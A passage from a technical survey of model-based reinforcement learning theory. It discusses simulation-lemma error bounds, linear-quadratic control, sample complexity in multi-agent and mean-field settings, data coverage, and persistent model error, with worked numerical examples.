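*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) uses a version of this split. The learner groups similar states, which causes an error that more data do not remove. The proof adds this error to the statistical error, applies a single function of the horizon to the sum, and doubles the result. For transition errors over $T$ steps, that function grows roughly as $T^2$, just as the horizon factor grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

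Both errors have the same multiplier, so lowering one by 0.01 and raising the other by 0.01 leaves the bound unchanged. *Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) studies this tradeoff. Grouping states more finely lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because each group contains less data. The paper's algorithm uses statistical tests to choose between groupings.

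Other agents can also cause a persistent error. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that learns to accelerate when the adjacent car moves, although both cars are responding to a green light. If the recorded drivers always act the same way in the same situation, more recordings cannot separate the effect of an action from the intention behind it. Ghosh therefore replaces a fraction $\sigma$ of the recorded agents' actions with random ones. The simulation lemma then gives a bound on the value error under new policies that scales with $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$, so quadrupling $\sigma$ halves the bound. In experiments on three coordination tasks, randomisation reduced the value error under adversarial policies by up to a factor of 100.

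### When the horizon factor is too pessimistic

In the last row of the table, the floor is about twice the largest value that any policy could earn, so the bound is useless. Lobel and Parr explain why the simulation lemma overstates large errors. Its proof lets the model misplace a further share $e$ of the probability at every step, and these shares eventually add up to more than the whole. If the model and the true system start in the same state, their state distributions after $t$ steps still overlap by at least $(1-e)^t$, which never falls below zero. Tracking this overlap gives a smaller bound,

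$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma e)},$$

when the rewards are exact. For small $e$ it is close to the simulation lemma. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the simulation lemma allows a value error of 18, but the tighter bound allows only 6.4.

The tighter bound cannot be reduced in general. Suppose a car earns 1 per step forever, but the model gives it a 5% chance per step of breaking down permanently. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the car's true value is 10 and its value under the model is 6.9. The error of 3.1 equals the tighter bound.

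Even the tighter bound can be too loose to give a useful guarantee. For $\gamma = 0.999$ and a persistent error of 0.001, it allows a value error of about 500. The bound on planning loss is twice that, almost 1,000, which is nearly the maximum possible return.

Total variation distance can be too strict, because it ignores how far apart two states are. If a model always places a car one block from where it ends up, its total variation error is 1, the maximum, even though one block may hardly matter to future earnings. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) study controllers that treat an estimate of the state as exact. They measure each step's transition error by distance and weight it by how steeply the optimal value changes between nearby states. The factor of two remains, but the weight can be much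 smaller than the full range of values.

In the car example, suppose a policy's value changes by at most 0.1 per block. One wrong step then contributes at most $\gamma \times 0.1$ to the value error, and the same recursion as before bounds the total error by $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. The simulation lemma with $e = 1$ gives a bound of 90.

### Why the errors do not simply add in linear-quadratic control

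Under the simulation lemma, we can bound the total loss by bounding the loss from each error separately and adding the results. This also works with the tighter bound of Lobel and Parr, whose slope decreases as $e$ grows, so the sum of two separate bounds is at least as large as the bound for the combined error. In linear-quadratic control, the loss rises faster as the error grows, so adding separate losses can understate the total.

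A linear-quadratic problem has the dynamics

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control and $w_t$ random noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The controller minimises the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties on the state and on the control effort. The best controller is a fixed matrix $K^\star$, with $u_t = K^\star x_t$.

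Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a planner that knows $Q$ and $R$ but has estimates of $A$ and $B$ that are off by at most $\varepsilon$. It computes a controller $\hat K$ as if the estimates were exact. If $J$ is the cost of a controller in the true system, they prove that

$$J(\hat K) - J(K^\star) \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2,$$

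where $C$ depends on the true system and the penalties. The loss is quadratic because $K^\star$ minimises the cost, so the cost curve is flat there and a small change in the controller has almost no effect. The error in $\hat K$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and an exact formula gives the extra cost as a quadratic function of that error.

For example, let $x$ be the surplus of cars in a district and $u$ the number of cars the dispatcher sends in, which is negative when cars are sent away. The surplus follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$, where $a = 1$ and the noise $w_t$ has variance 1, and the cost per step is $x^2 + u^2$. The optimal rule is $u = -0.618x$, and its average cost is 1.618. Solving the same problem with a value of $a$ that is too high gives the following losses.

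| Error in $a$ | Error squared | Extra cost in the true system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0052 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0209 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0472 |

The extra cost is about 2.1 times the squared error. Now suppose the epistemic error is 0.1 and the persistent error is 0.05, both in the same direction. The total error is 0.15 and the loss is 0.047, but adding the separate losses would give only 0.026. The missing part comes from the cross term in

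$$(e_{\text{ep}} + e_{\text{per}})^2 = e_{\text{ep}}^2 + 2\,e_{\text{ep}}\,e_{\text{per}} + e_{\text{per}}^2 .$$

The left-hand side is 0.0225, the separate squares add up to 0.0125, and the cross term is 0.01.

More data shrinks the cross term but does not affect $e_{\text{per}}^2$. Parameter errors usually fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples, so a hundred times more data would reduce the epistemic error to 0.01. Its square would then be 0.0001 and the cross term 0.001, but the persistent error squared would still be 0.0025. Without a persistent error the loss would fall like $1/N$, but the cross term falls only like $1/\sqrt N$. An analyst who wants separate terms can replace the squared sum with $2e_{\text{ep}}^2 + 2e_{\text{per}}^2$, which is never smaller, but this doubles the term that remains as $N$ grows.

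If the fitted parameters scatter evenly around the limit model, the cross term is negative as often as it is positive and averages out over many fits. A company that fits one model and deploys one controller gets no such averaging, so a guarantee for that controller has to include the cross term.

### The accuracy condition and fragile systems

The quadratic bound holds only while its right-hand side is smaller than the noise variance $\sigma_w^2$. This condition keeps the error small enough for the controller to stabilise the true system. With a larger error, the state might grow without limit, which would make the cost infinite.

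For the district example, the constants in the general theorem of Mania and colleagues require the error in $a$ to be below about 0.0009. This condition is very conservative here, since the losses in the table follow the quadratic pattern at errors more than a hundred times larger. But collecting more data will not make the theorem reliably apply, because with a persistent error of 0.05 even the limit model does not meet the condition. An analyst therefore has to check the condition against the total error, not just the epistemic part.

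Mania and colleagues compare their result with a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which is designed to allow for model error. The bound on the robust controller's loss grows linearly with the error instead of quadratically, but it holds for larger errors. In the district example, it allows a total error of up to 0.076. If the persistent error is 0.05, the epistemic error can be up to 0.026, which is achievable with enough data.

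Mania and colleagues also prove a quadratic bound for controllers that see only noisy measurements of the state. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the constant can be in this setting. A small parameter error $\varepsilon$ in one direction adds about $\tfrac12 H \varepsilon^2$ to the cost, where $H$ is the curvature of the cost. In the district example, $H$ is about 4.2. Lee and colleagues construct a system where $H$ is approximately $2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$, with $\sigma$ setting both the sensor noise and the penalty on control. Reducing $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 makes $H$ about 1,000 times larger, although the optimal cost approaches a constant. With less sensor noise and a smaller control penalty, the optimal controller is more aggressive, so small model errors add more cost.

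They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better than certainty equivalence once data are plentiful. When the model class contains the true system, any algorithm has a worst-case extra cost, over systems near the true one, of at least

$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H F^{-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one trajectory reveals about each parameter. With several parameters, $H$ and $F$ are matrices, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the contributions from all directions. Certainty equivalence approaches twice this lower bound, provided its controller stabilises the system.

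If the model class does not contain the true system, the estimate converges to the best-fitting model in the class. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the modeller fixes one entry of $B$ at a value that is wrong by $\varepsilon$. The remaining parameter converges to its true value, but the extra cost still scales with $\varepsilon^2 H$ and can become arbitrarily large as $\sigma$ approaches zero. A small persistent error is therefore harmless only if the system is not very sensitive to it. Designing the controller as if the sensors were noisier makes it more robust, but it then performs somewhat worse when data are abundant.

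### A floor in the bound may not be a real loss

An upper bound limits how large the loss could be, so the controller may lose nothing even if the bound has a positive floor. When the controller chooses from a finite list of actions, a model error causes no loss unless it changes the choice.

Suppose the model's predicted value for each action is off by at most $g$. The best action's predicted value is then at least its true value minus $g$, and any other action's predicted value is at most its true value plus $g$. The action gap is the difference in true value between the best action and the second best. If it is more than $2g$, the best action still has the highest predicted value, so the controller picks it.

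In the weather coin example, the same persistent error is harmless in one state but reduces reward in another. The limit model's estimate of each call's expected reward is off by 0.2 on both dry and wet days, so the general bound allows a loss of 0.4. On dry days, the expected reward is 0.8 for "heads" and 0.2 for "tails". This gap of 0.6 is larger than 0.4, so the controller makes the right call. On wet days, "tails" leads by only 0.2 and the controller makes the wrong call, so wet days account for the whole error floor.

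In a problem with many steps, the value of an action includes everything that follows under the best later choices, and the error in this value is again at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a persistent error of 0.01 keeps the bound on lost value at or above 1.8. But if the value of the best action exceeds that of every other action by at least 2 in every state, the controller is exactly optimal once the total error is below $2/180$, or about 0.011. With the same persistent error, an epistemic error under 0.001 is then enough for zero loss. If the gap is smaller than $2g$ in only a few states, the controller can choose a suboptimal action only in those states.

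The permanently earning car also shows that misjudging a value doesn't always mean losing it. The model undervalues the car by 3.1, the largest error possible for that distance, but nothing is lost because the car has no alternative actions.

A model can also have the wrong transition probabilities and still rank every action correctly. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses models that merge states only if each action has the same optimal value in all of them. For example, two districts might have different traffic while each dispatch decision is worth the same in both. A model that merges them has the wrong transition probabilities for each district, but with unlimited data its optimal values are exact. The proof applies the triangle inequality to optimal values instead of transition probabilities, and the persistent term disappears.

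An analyst rarely knows the true action gap, because estimating it requires the model that may be wrong. A lead of more than $4g$ in the model is enough, since the true lead must then exceed $2g$. This requires a trustworthy bound on $g$ that includes the persistent error. To show that a loss is real, the analyst needs a lower bound on the loss or a direct comparison in the true system.

The action gap can also disappear over time. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a retailer whose demand model comes from old sales records. If the retailer keeps placing its usual order and sells out, it cannot tell from the records whether a larger order would also have sold. Suppose the usual order starts out better by 0.02 per period, but the larger order's payoff improves by 0.001 each period. The outdated model causes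 no loss for the first 20 periods. The retailer then loses a total of about 5 over the next 100 periods, or about 20 over the next 200. Parikh and colleagues prove that, when the change affects only an action that the policy never takes, the loss eventually grows with the square of the number of periods, even if the retailer keeps refitting the model to its own sales.

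## Bounding the error that more data removes

Epistemic error is a sampling error, so an analyst can calculate how many records will bring it below a chosen level. This is harder with several agents because the number of joint actions grows very fast as agents are added, and the records may not include the joint actions that matter.

### Estimating one distribution

Take one state and one joint action, and suppose the logs hold $n$ independent records of what happened next. There are $S$ possible outcomes, and the model sets each outcome's probability to its share of the records. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) gives a bound on the error that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

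$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P, \bar P) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{S}{4n}}.$$

The first term is a margin for an unlucky sample, and the second bounds the average error over many possible samples. The bound can still fail, with probability at most $\delta$. In the earlier example, congestion followed on 30 of 40 occasions. With two outcomes and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.194 + 0.112 \approx 0.31$, so the estimate of 0.75 is very rough. With 4,000 records, the bound is 0.03.

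Both terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many records make the error ten times smaller. This is because the average of $n$ independent results has $1/n$ of the variance of a single result, and its typical error is the square root of that variance. No estimator can improve on this rate in general. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) proves that any estimator needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of every distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$, because estimating the bias of a coin already takes that many.

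The required sample size grows slowly with the confidence level, since cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.05% raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ only from 3.0 to 7.6. It grows faster with the number of outcomes, $S$. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) explains that about $S/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate the probability of every set of outcomes to within $\varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest error over all $2^S$ of these sets. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, derive tighter bounds, which help most when there are many outcomes. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, also cover infinitely many outcomes, but their distance omits the factor of $\tfrac12$.

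*How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) points out that, in return for the $S$ term, the bound holds for the mean of every bounded function at once. It therefore covers every value function a planner might compute, including one computed from the same data.

The inequality bounds the distance to the limit model $\bar P$, whether or not $\bar P$ equals the true system.

### Every state and joint action at once

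A planner uses the whole model, so the bound has to hold for every pair of state and joint action simultaneously. The usual tool is the union bound: the chance that at least one of $M$ events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If each pair's bound fails with probability at most $\delta/M$, the chance of any failure is at most $\delta$. The largest epistemic error then satisfies

$$e_{\text{ep}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{S}{4n}}, \qquad M = S \prod_i A_i,$$

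where $A_i$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$, $S$ is now the number of states, and $n$ is the number of records for each pair.

The number of agents affects the logarithm only slightly but determines how many pairs need records. The table assumes 100 states, four actions per agent, a target error of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Agents | Pairs of state and joint action | Records per pair | Records in total |
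|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20,300 | 8.1 million |
| 2 | 1,600 | 21,200 | 34 million |
| 5 | 102,400 | 23,700 | 2.4 billion |
| 10 | 104,857,600 | 27,400 | 2.9 trillion |

Going from one agent to ten raises the records per pair by about a third and the total by a factor of more than 350,000. If the state includes every agent's position, the number of states grows exponentially too.

Even an error of 0.05 is too large for a useful guarantee. With this error and $\gamma = 0.9$, the simulation lemma bounds the planning loss by 9, while the largest possible value is 10.

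### Sample sizes for an approximate equilibrium

Subramanian and colleagues work out how many samples a planner needs to find an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a joint policy with an equilibrium gap of at most $\alpha$. They multiply values by $1-\gamma$, so $\alpha$ is on the same scale as a single reward.

They begin with a robustness result. Suppose the planner finds an exact equilibrium of the fitted game, and hold every player's policy fixed except player $i$'s. Player $i$ now faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities are averages over the other players' actions, so if the joint model is off by at most $e$ at every joint action, player $i$'s process is also off by at most $e$. The single-agent bound on planning loss therefore applies to each player in turn. With exact rewards, player $i$ can gain at most

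$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{span}(\hat V^i),$$

where $\mathrm{span}(\hat V^i)$ is the difference between the player's best and worst states in the fitted game.

Using the span can make the bound much tighter. Subramanian and colleagues test the result on a game with three states and two players, where the model's transition probabilities are off by up to 0.05 and its rewards by 0.01. If the analyst knows only that player 1's modelled rewards vary by 0.9, the bound on that player's gain from deviating is 0.83, which is almost useless. But the three states are worth nearly the same to player 1, so errors in the probability of reaching each one matter little. Their values have a span of 0.016, and using this span reduces the bound to 0.034. The player's true gain is 0.0053.

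Both sample-size bounds assume a simulator that the learner can query $n$ times at every state and joint action. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the values. Ignoring logarithms, it requires $n$ of order $1/((1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2)$. The second uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, and this reduces the order to $1/((1-\gamma)\alpha^2)$. For the three-state game with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, the first bound gives 11,122,695 samples for each pair of state and joint action, and the second gives 833,348. The second figure sets an unknown constant to 64, but the paper shows only that the constant is at least 64, so the theorem's guarantee may require more samples.

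In 1,000 simulated runs with 833,348 samples per pair, most gains from deviating were below 0.0001, which is one thousandth of the target. The bound is safe for this game but extremely loose.

The proofs also seem to have a gap. They use a result that requires the decision process to be fixed before sampling, but apply it to the process a player faces when the others follow their fitted policies. That process depends on the samples because those policies were computed from them.

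The total variation bound avoids the problem because it covers all value functions at once. Combined with the robustness result, it requires about 198,000 samples per pair for the same game, fewer than either of the published figures. The advantage disappears as the number of states grows. With 100 states, this method needs about 1.4 million samples per pair, while the Bernstein formula, again with a constant of 64, needs about 1.0 million.

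### Competing players and the number of actions

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value. Subramanian and colleagues use this to show that an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium gives each player at least the value of the game minus $\alpha$. So the equilibrium gap also bounds lost value, which it doesn't in general-sum games.

*Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* studies the plug-in approach for two such players, with $A$ and $B$ actions. To estimate the equilibrium value to within $\varepsilon$, the approach needs a total number of samples of order

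$$\frac{S\,A\,B}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

again ignoring logarithms. The exponent is 3 because these values omit the factor $1-\gamma$; on a common scale, the rate matches the Bernstein bound of Subramanian and colleagues. The proof deals directly with the dependence between the fitted model and the values computed from it, using an auxiliary game.

Finding good policies is harder than estimating the value. With an arbitrary planner, the paper's guarantee requires a number of samples that scales as $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, which is a hundred times as many at $\gamma = 0.9$. A smooth planner, whose policies change only a little when the estimated values change a little, restores the $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ scaling. Adding a small reward for randomising is one way to make a planner smooth.

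Whether any method could avoid the product $AB$ depends on when the learner finds out the rewards. If it learns them only after sampling, every method needs a number of samples proportional to $AB$, because the rewards might depend on any of the joint actions. If it knows them in advance, the best lower bound in the paper is proportional to $A+B$. With two agents that have 100 actions each, $AB$ is 10,000 and $A+B$ is 200, but with a single agent the difference disappears.

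A model-based learner has to estimate the transitions for every joint action, so the number of samples it needs grows with the product of the agents' action counts in both cases. The paper suggests that model-free methods might need only the sum, and cites concurrent work that achieves this in a related setting. The advantage of a model is that it can be reused. A company that wants to compare many reward functions, such as different weights on waiting time and fuel, can plan for all of them from the same samples, and the number of samples required grows only logarithmically with the number of reward functions.

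### M³-UCRL: one agent stands for the population

Pásztor and colleagues avoid the growth in joint actions with a mean-field model of cooperating agents. Their algorithm, M³-UCRL, models one representative agent, whose next state is

$$s' = f(s, a, \mu) + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the population over states. The function $f$ is unknown. The algorithm learns it from the real system over a series of episodes of $H$ steps each:

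1. From all the data so far, fit a prediction $m(z)$ and a width $\sigma(z)$ for every input $z = (s, a, \mu)$. The width is large where the data say little about $f$.
2. Collect all the functions that stay within $\beta\sigma(z)$ of $m(z)$ everywhere, where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. These are the plausible dynamics.
3. Choose the policy and the plausible dynamics that together give the highest predicted reward.
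4. Have every agent follow this policy for one episode, record what happens to the representative agent, and reset the system.

Step 3 is optimistic planning. If the true $f$ is among the plausible functions, a policy that achieves the reward the planner predicted is at least as good as the optimum. If the policy achieves less, the agents must have visited inputs where the width was large, and the new data will reduce the width there. The algorithm therefore explores only where a high reward is still plausible.

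Pásztor and colleagues measure performance by regret, the suboptimality summed over $T$ episodes. With high probability it is at most of order

$$\beta_T\, L_r (1+L_\pi)\, \Lambda_T^{H-1} \sqrt{H^3\, T\, I_T}.$$

$L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how steeply the reward and the policy can change, and $\Lambda_T$ grows with $\beta$ and with the steepness of the dynamics. $I_T$ is the sum of the squared widths over all episodes, for the least informative data that could have arrived. If $I_T$ and $\beta_T$ grow slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero.

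The number of agents does not appear in the bound. The bound for a comparable algorithm that models $N$ agents separately has an extra factor of $N^{H/2}$, which is 10,000 for 100 agents and four-step episodes. However, the bound depends strongly on the episode length $H$. Since $\Lambda_T$ depends on $\beta$, doubling $\beta$ can multiply the bound by up to $2^H$.

In a simulation, agents started in one corner of a four-room building and had to spread out evenly. After 30 episodes of 21 steps, M³-UCRL earned a reward of 77.86, compared with 78.26 for a policy optimised with known dynamics. Doubling $\beta$ could multiply the regret bound for this task by about two million, so the theorem does little to explain why the algorithm learned so fast.

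### What calibration assumes

The regret bound requires calibrated widths, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $f(z)$ lies within $\beta\sigma(z)$ of the prediction for every input and in every episode. This assumption is strong because it rules out persistent error at any input where the widths shrink to zero, since the prediction must then converge to the truth.

Gaussian processes, which predict by interpolating smoothly between observations, satisfy the assumption if the true dynamics are as smooth as the model assumes. Neural networks are not calibrated by default, although the widths of their uncertainty intervals can be adjusted against data. The four-room experiment used an ensemble of neural networks. It also had doorways where a slight change of direction decided whether an agent passed through or hit a wall, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's assumption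 that the dynamics change gradually.

If the true dynamics lie outside the model class, the widths still shrink, but around the wrong function. After 10,000 tosses of the weather coin, a 95% interval for a single fixed bias runs from about 0.59 to 0.61. The true bias is outside this interval on both dry and wet days, and more tosses would only narrow the interval. The controller keeps losing 0.1 per toss relative to a caller who watches the weather, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

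Optimism can also fail less visibly when the truth is outside the plausible set, because the highest predicted reward may then be lower than what the best policy earns. The planner may choose a worse policy whose actual reward matches the prediction, and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

An analyst could restore calibration by adding a constant to the widths, such as the coin's persistent error of 0.2. But the widths would then never fall below 0.2, so $I_T$ would grow at least in proportion to $T$, and the persistent error would keep the bound on average regret from approaching zero.

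### Coverage

The sample sizes for Markov games assume that the learner can query a simulator at any state and joint action. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption avoids the problem of exploration, and that a learner without a simulator may need more samples. A company usually has logs from one joint policy, so the number of records for each state and joint action depends on what that policy did. Where there are no records, the bound on epistemic error doesn't apply, and the model's prediction is a default or an extrapolation.

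Suppose a dispatcher has always sent exactly one of two drivers to the airport, alternating between them. Each driver has gone half the time and stayed half the time, so the logs cover each driver's individual actions well. But the logs contain no case of both going, and more records from the same dispatcher wouldn't add one. If a new controller sends both, its model may be badly wrong however much of this data the company has.

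Coverage can be measured by comparing two frequencies. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of records at a pair, and $d(s,a)$ the share of discounted time that the comparison policy spends there. The largest ratio $d/\rho$ is a concentrability coefficient, $C$. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, use a closely related coefficient that is never larger than this ratio. Their bound on the error in the optimal policy's value contains the term

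$$\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C \ln(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $|\mathcal M|$ is the size of the model class, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. A coefficient 200 times larger therefore requires 200 times more data.

When agents act independently, their ratios multiply. If ten drivers each go to the airport on half of the recorded occasions, the ratio is 2 for a driver who always goes, but $2^{10}$, or 1,024, for a controller that always sends all ten. Bounding the equilibrium gap requires still wider coverage, because the data must also include what happens when each agent deviates.

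Wen and colleagues distinguish global coverage, where the ratio is bounded for every policy, from partial coverage, where it is bounded only for an optimal one. They rely on partial coverage and plan pessimistically. Their planner considers all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and picks the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. In situations the data don't cover, the worst model can predict very low value, so the planner tends to avoid policies that lead there. This suits connected vehicles, where real-world trials are expensive and mistakes can be catastrophic.

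The full bound also has a remainder that does not shrink with data. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, it exceeds 500 times the largest possible reward, although no policy's value can exceed 10 times that reward. The remainder is this large because the proof bounds the error of a linear approximation crudely, by adding the sizes of the two quantities being compared. It is therefore an artefact of the proof and doesn't show that the vehicles would lose anything.

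### When exploration is possible

Targeted exploration can fix poor coverage if the controller can reach the missing joint action, repeat it and record the result. Suppose the company wants to know how often the airport road jams when all ten drivers go. With two outcomes and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,500 trials are enough to estimate the probability of a jam to within 0.05. If the drivers choose independently and each goes half the time, all ten go together once in 1,024 occasions on average, so the company would need about 1.5 million records. A dispatcher who deliberately sends all ten would need only about 1,500.

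M³-UCRL chooses such experiments automatically, but it tries them on the whole population and assumes that the system resets after each episode. A simulator is easy to reset, and a city may roughly reset overnight, except that crashes cannot be undone.

Some experiments are prohibited or too dangerous to run. If the same rule also applies to the new controller and the comparison policy, the missing data do no harm, because neither policy will use that joint action. The difficult cases are actions that can't be rehearsed but that the controller might one day need, such as sending every car out of a flooded district at once. The company would learn more about such an evacuation from one trial run than from years of ordinary traffic, but it can't close the city to hold one.

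Model error at state-action pairs that the logs never reach persists in practice, although more data could in principle remove it. Suppose the comparison policy spends 1% of its discounted time at such pairs, and the model is exact everywhere else. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the model's estimate of that policy's value can still be off by up to $90 \times 0.01 = 0.9$, out of a maximum of 10. An analyst should count this amount in the error floor until someone is allowed to collect data at those pairs.

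## Bounding the error that more data leaves in place

Increasing the sample size does not bound the persistent error, so an analyst has to derive a bound from how the modellers simplified the system. Depending on the simplification, the bound may involve how quickly the dynamics change, how many agents there are, how strongly they affect one another, or what history the model omits.

### A model class that is too small

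A taxi earns more in a busy zone, but busy zones go quiet sooner when many taxis are there. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* simulates such a fleet. If $m$ is the share of taxis in busy zones, a taxi that stays in a busy zone is in a quiet one at the next step with probability $0.2 + 0.7m$. A company that does not know this formula has to choose a functional form before fitting it to data.

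The paper approximates each transition probability by a weighted sum of $d$ chosen functions of the population $\mu$, and learns the weights $w_j$:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a, \mu) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(\mu)\, w_j(s' \mid s, a).$$

With the functions $1$, $m$ and $m^2$, the sum can match the simulated fleet exactly, so the persistent error is zero. Suppose the modeller instead divides the range of $m$ into six equal bins and fits one probability for each. Each fitted probability converges to the average over the data in its bin, which can differ from the true probability by up to $0.7/6$, or about 0.12. In general, the error is at most the bin width times the rate at which the probabilities change with the population.

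The paper's loss bound is proportional to a mismatch constant $\lambda$, the largest error in any predicted one-step cost or transition distribution. With a finite log, $\lambda$ also includes epistemic error, but with unlimited data only the persistent error is left. If the population is infinite and each agent predicts the state of the population from the model, the extra cost is at most

$$2\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma K+\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

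Here $C$ is the largest one-step cost plus the rate at which costs change with the population. $K$ is the rate at which transition probabilities change with the population, plus the largest distance between the next-state distributions of agents in different states. If the agents observe the actual population, the bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The guarantee is worse for agents that observe the population than for agents that predict it, even though observing gives better information, because the two cases need different proofs. Agents that predict the population follow exactly the sequence of instructions that the planner computed, so the proof only tracks how far the real population drifts from the predicted one. Agents that observe the population change their instructions along with it, so the proof has to compare the model's optimal costs at two different populations.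 These costs may jump at the edge of a bin, so the proof substitutes the true optimal cost, which changes gradually, and this adds an error at every step. If the model's optimal cost changed as gradually as the true one, the same argument would give equal bounds, so the larger factor is not evidence that observing the population does harm.

Both bounds are far too loose for the simulated taxis. With the paper's discount factor of 0.7, $K$ is 1.3 and $C$ is 23.6, so the bound is about $1{,}230\lambda$ for taxis that predict the population and $4{,}100\lambda$ for taxis that observe it. The largest possible discounted cost is about 39, so the bounds are informative only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.03 and 0.009, respectively. With six equal bins, the error in the costs alone can be as large as 2. In the simulation, a policy learned with six bins did only slightly worse than one planned with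 the true model.

The theorem also requires $\gamma K < 1$, because otherwise small errors in the population can grow too fast. In the paper's example, every agent moves to state 0 with probability $m^2$, where $m$ is the share of agents already there. If all of them start in state 0, they all stay, but if 99% start there, only 28% are left after seven steps. An error of one percentage point in the starting population can therefore grow to 72 points in seven steps. In this example $K$ is 2, so the theorem covers only discount factors below 0.5.

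### Infinite populations and averaged limits

A mean-field planner computes a policy for an infinite population and then gives it to $N$ agents. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* measures the resulting error by $M_N$, the expected total variation distance between a distribution and the observed shares of $N$ agents drawn from it. $M_N$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, and more records about the same hundred taxis do not change it. The loss bound gains the term

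$$\frac{4\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}\,M_N.$$

With two kinds of zone, $M_N$ is at most about $0.4/\sqrt N$. The extra term for the simulated fleet is then about $976/\sqrt N$, which falls below 1 only when the fleet has some 950,000 taxis. The simulated losses fell roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, so the theorem gives the right rate, but its constant is too large to be useful for real fleets.

In *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026) study planners that replace a strict limit with an averaged one. Their system has $N$ separate decision processes, called arms, which share a budget. For example, the arms could be electric taxis that share enough chargers for a fifth of the fleet. Planning for all the taxis jointly is intractable, so the planner solves a relaxed problem in which only the long-run average number of taxis charging has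 to equal a fifth of the fleet. It can then plan for one taxi at a time. The taxis cannot follow this plan exactly, because sometimes too many are due to charge at once, so the actual policy follows it for as many taxis as the chargers allow.

If the arms are identical and have two actions each, and some further conditions hold, the lost reward per arm and step is at most

$$c_1 N\delta + c_2\, e^{-c_3 N},$$

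where $\delta$ bounds the error in one arm's transition distribution and the constants do not depend on $N$. The term $c_2 e^{-c_3N}$ is the price of the relaxation. It remains however many samples the planner has, but it falls exponentially as arms are added. If the arms differ from one another, the guarantee for the relaxation falls only like $1/\sqrt N$.

Wu and colleagues sample each arm's true transitions from a simulator, so their $\delta$ is entirely epistemic. But the inequality depends only on the size of $\delta$, so it also holds when part of $\delta$ is persistent. For example, if the model of a taxi's battery ignores cold weather, the resulting error enters the bound multiplied by $N$, and the bound gets worse as the fleet grows.

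The paper suggests dividing the arms into blocks, each with its own share of the budget, and running the learned policy separately in each block. The block size then replaces $N$. The table shows the trade-off for $\delta = 0.001$, with illustrative constants $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $c_3 = 0.1$.

| Arms per block | Bound from model error | Bound from relaxation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.368 | 0.378 |
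| 46 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | almost 0 | 1.000 |

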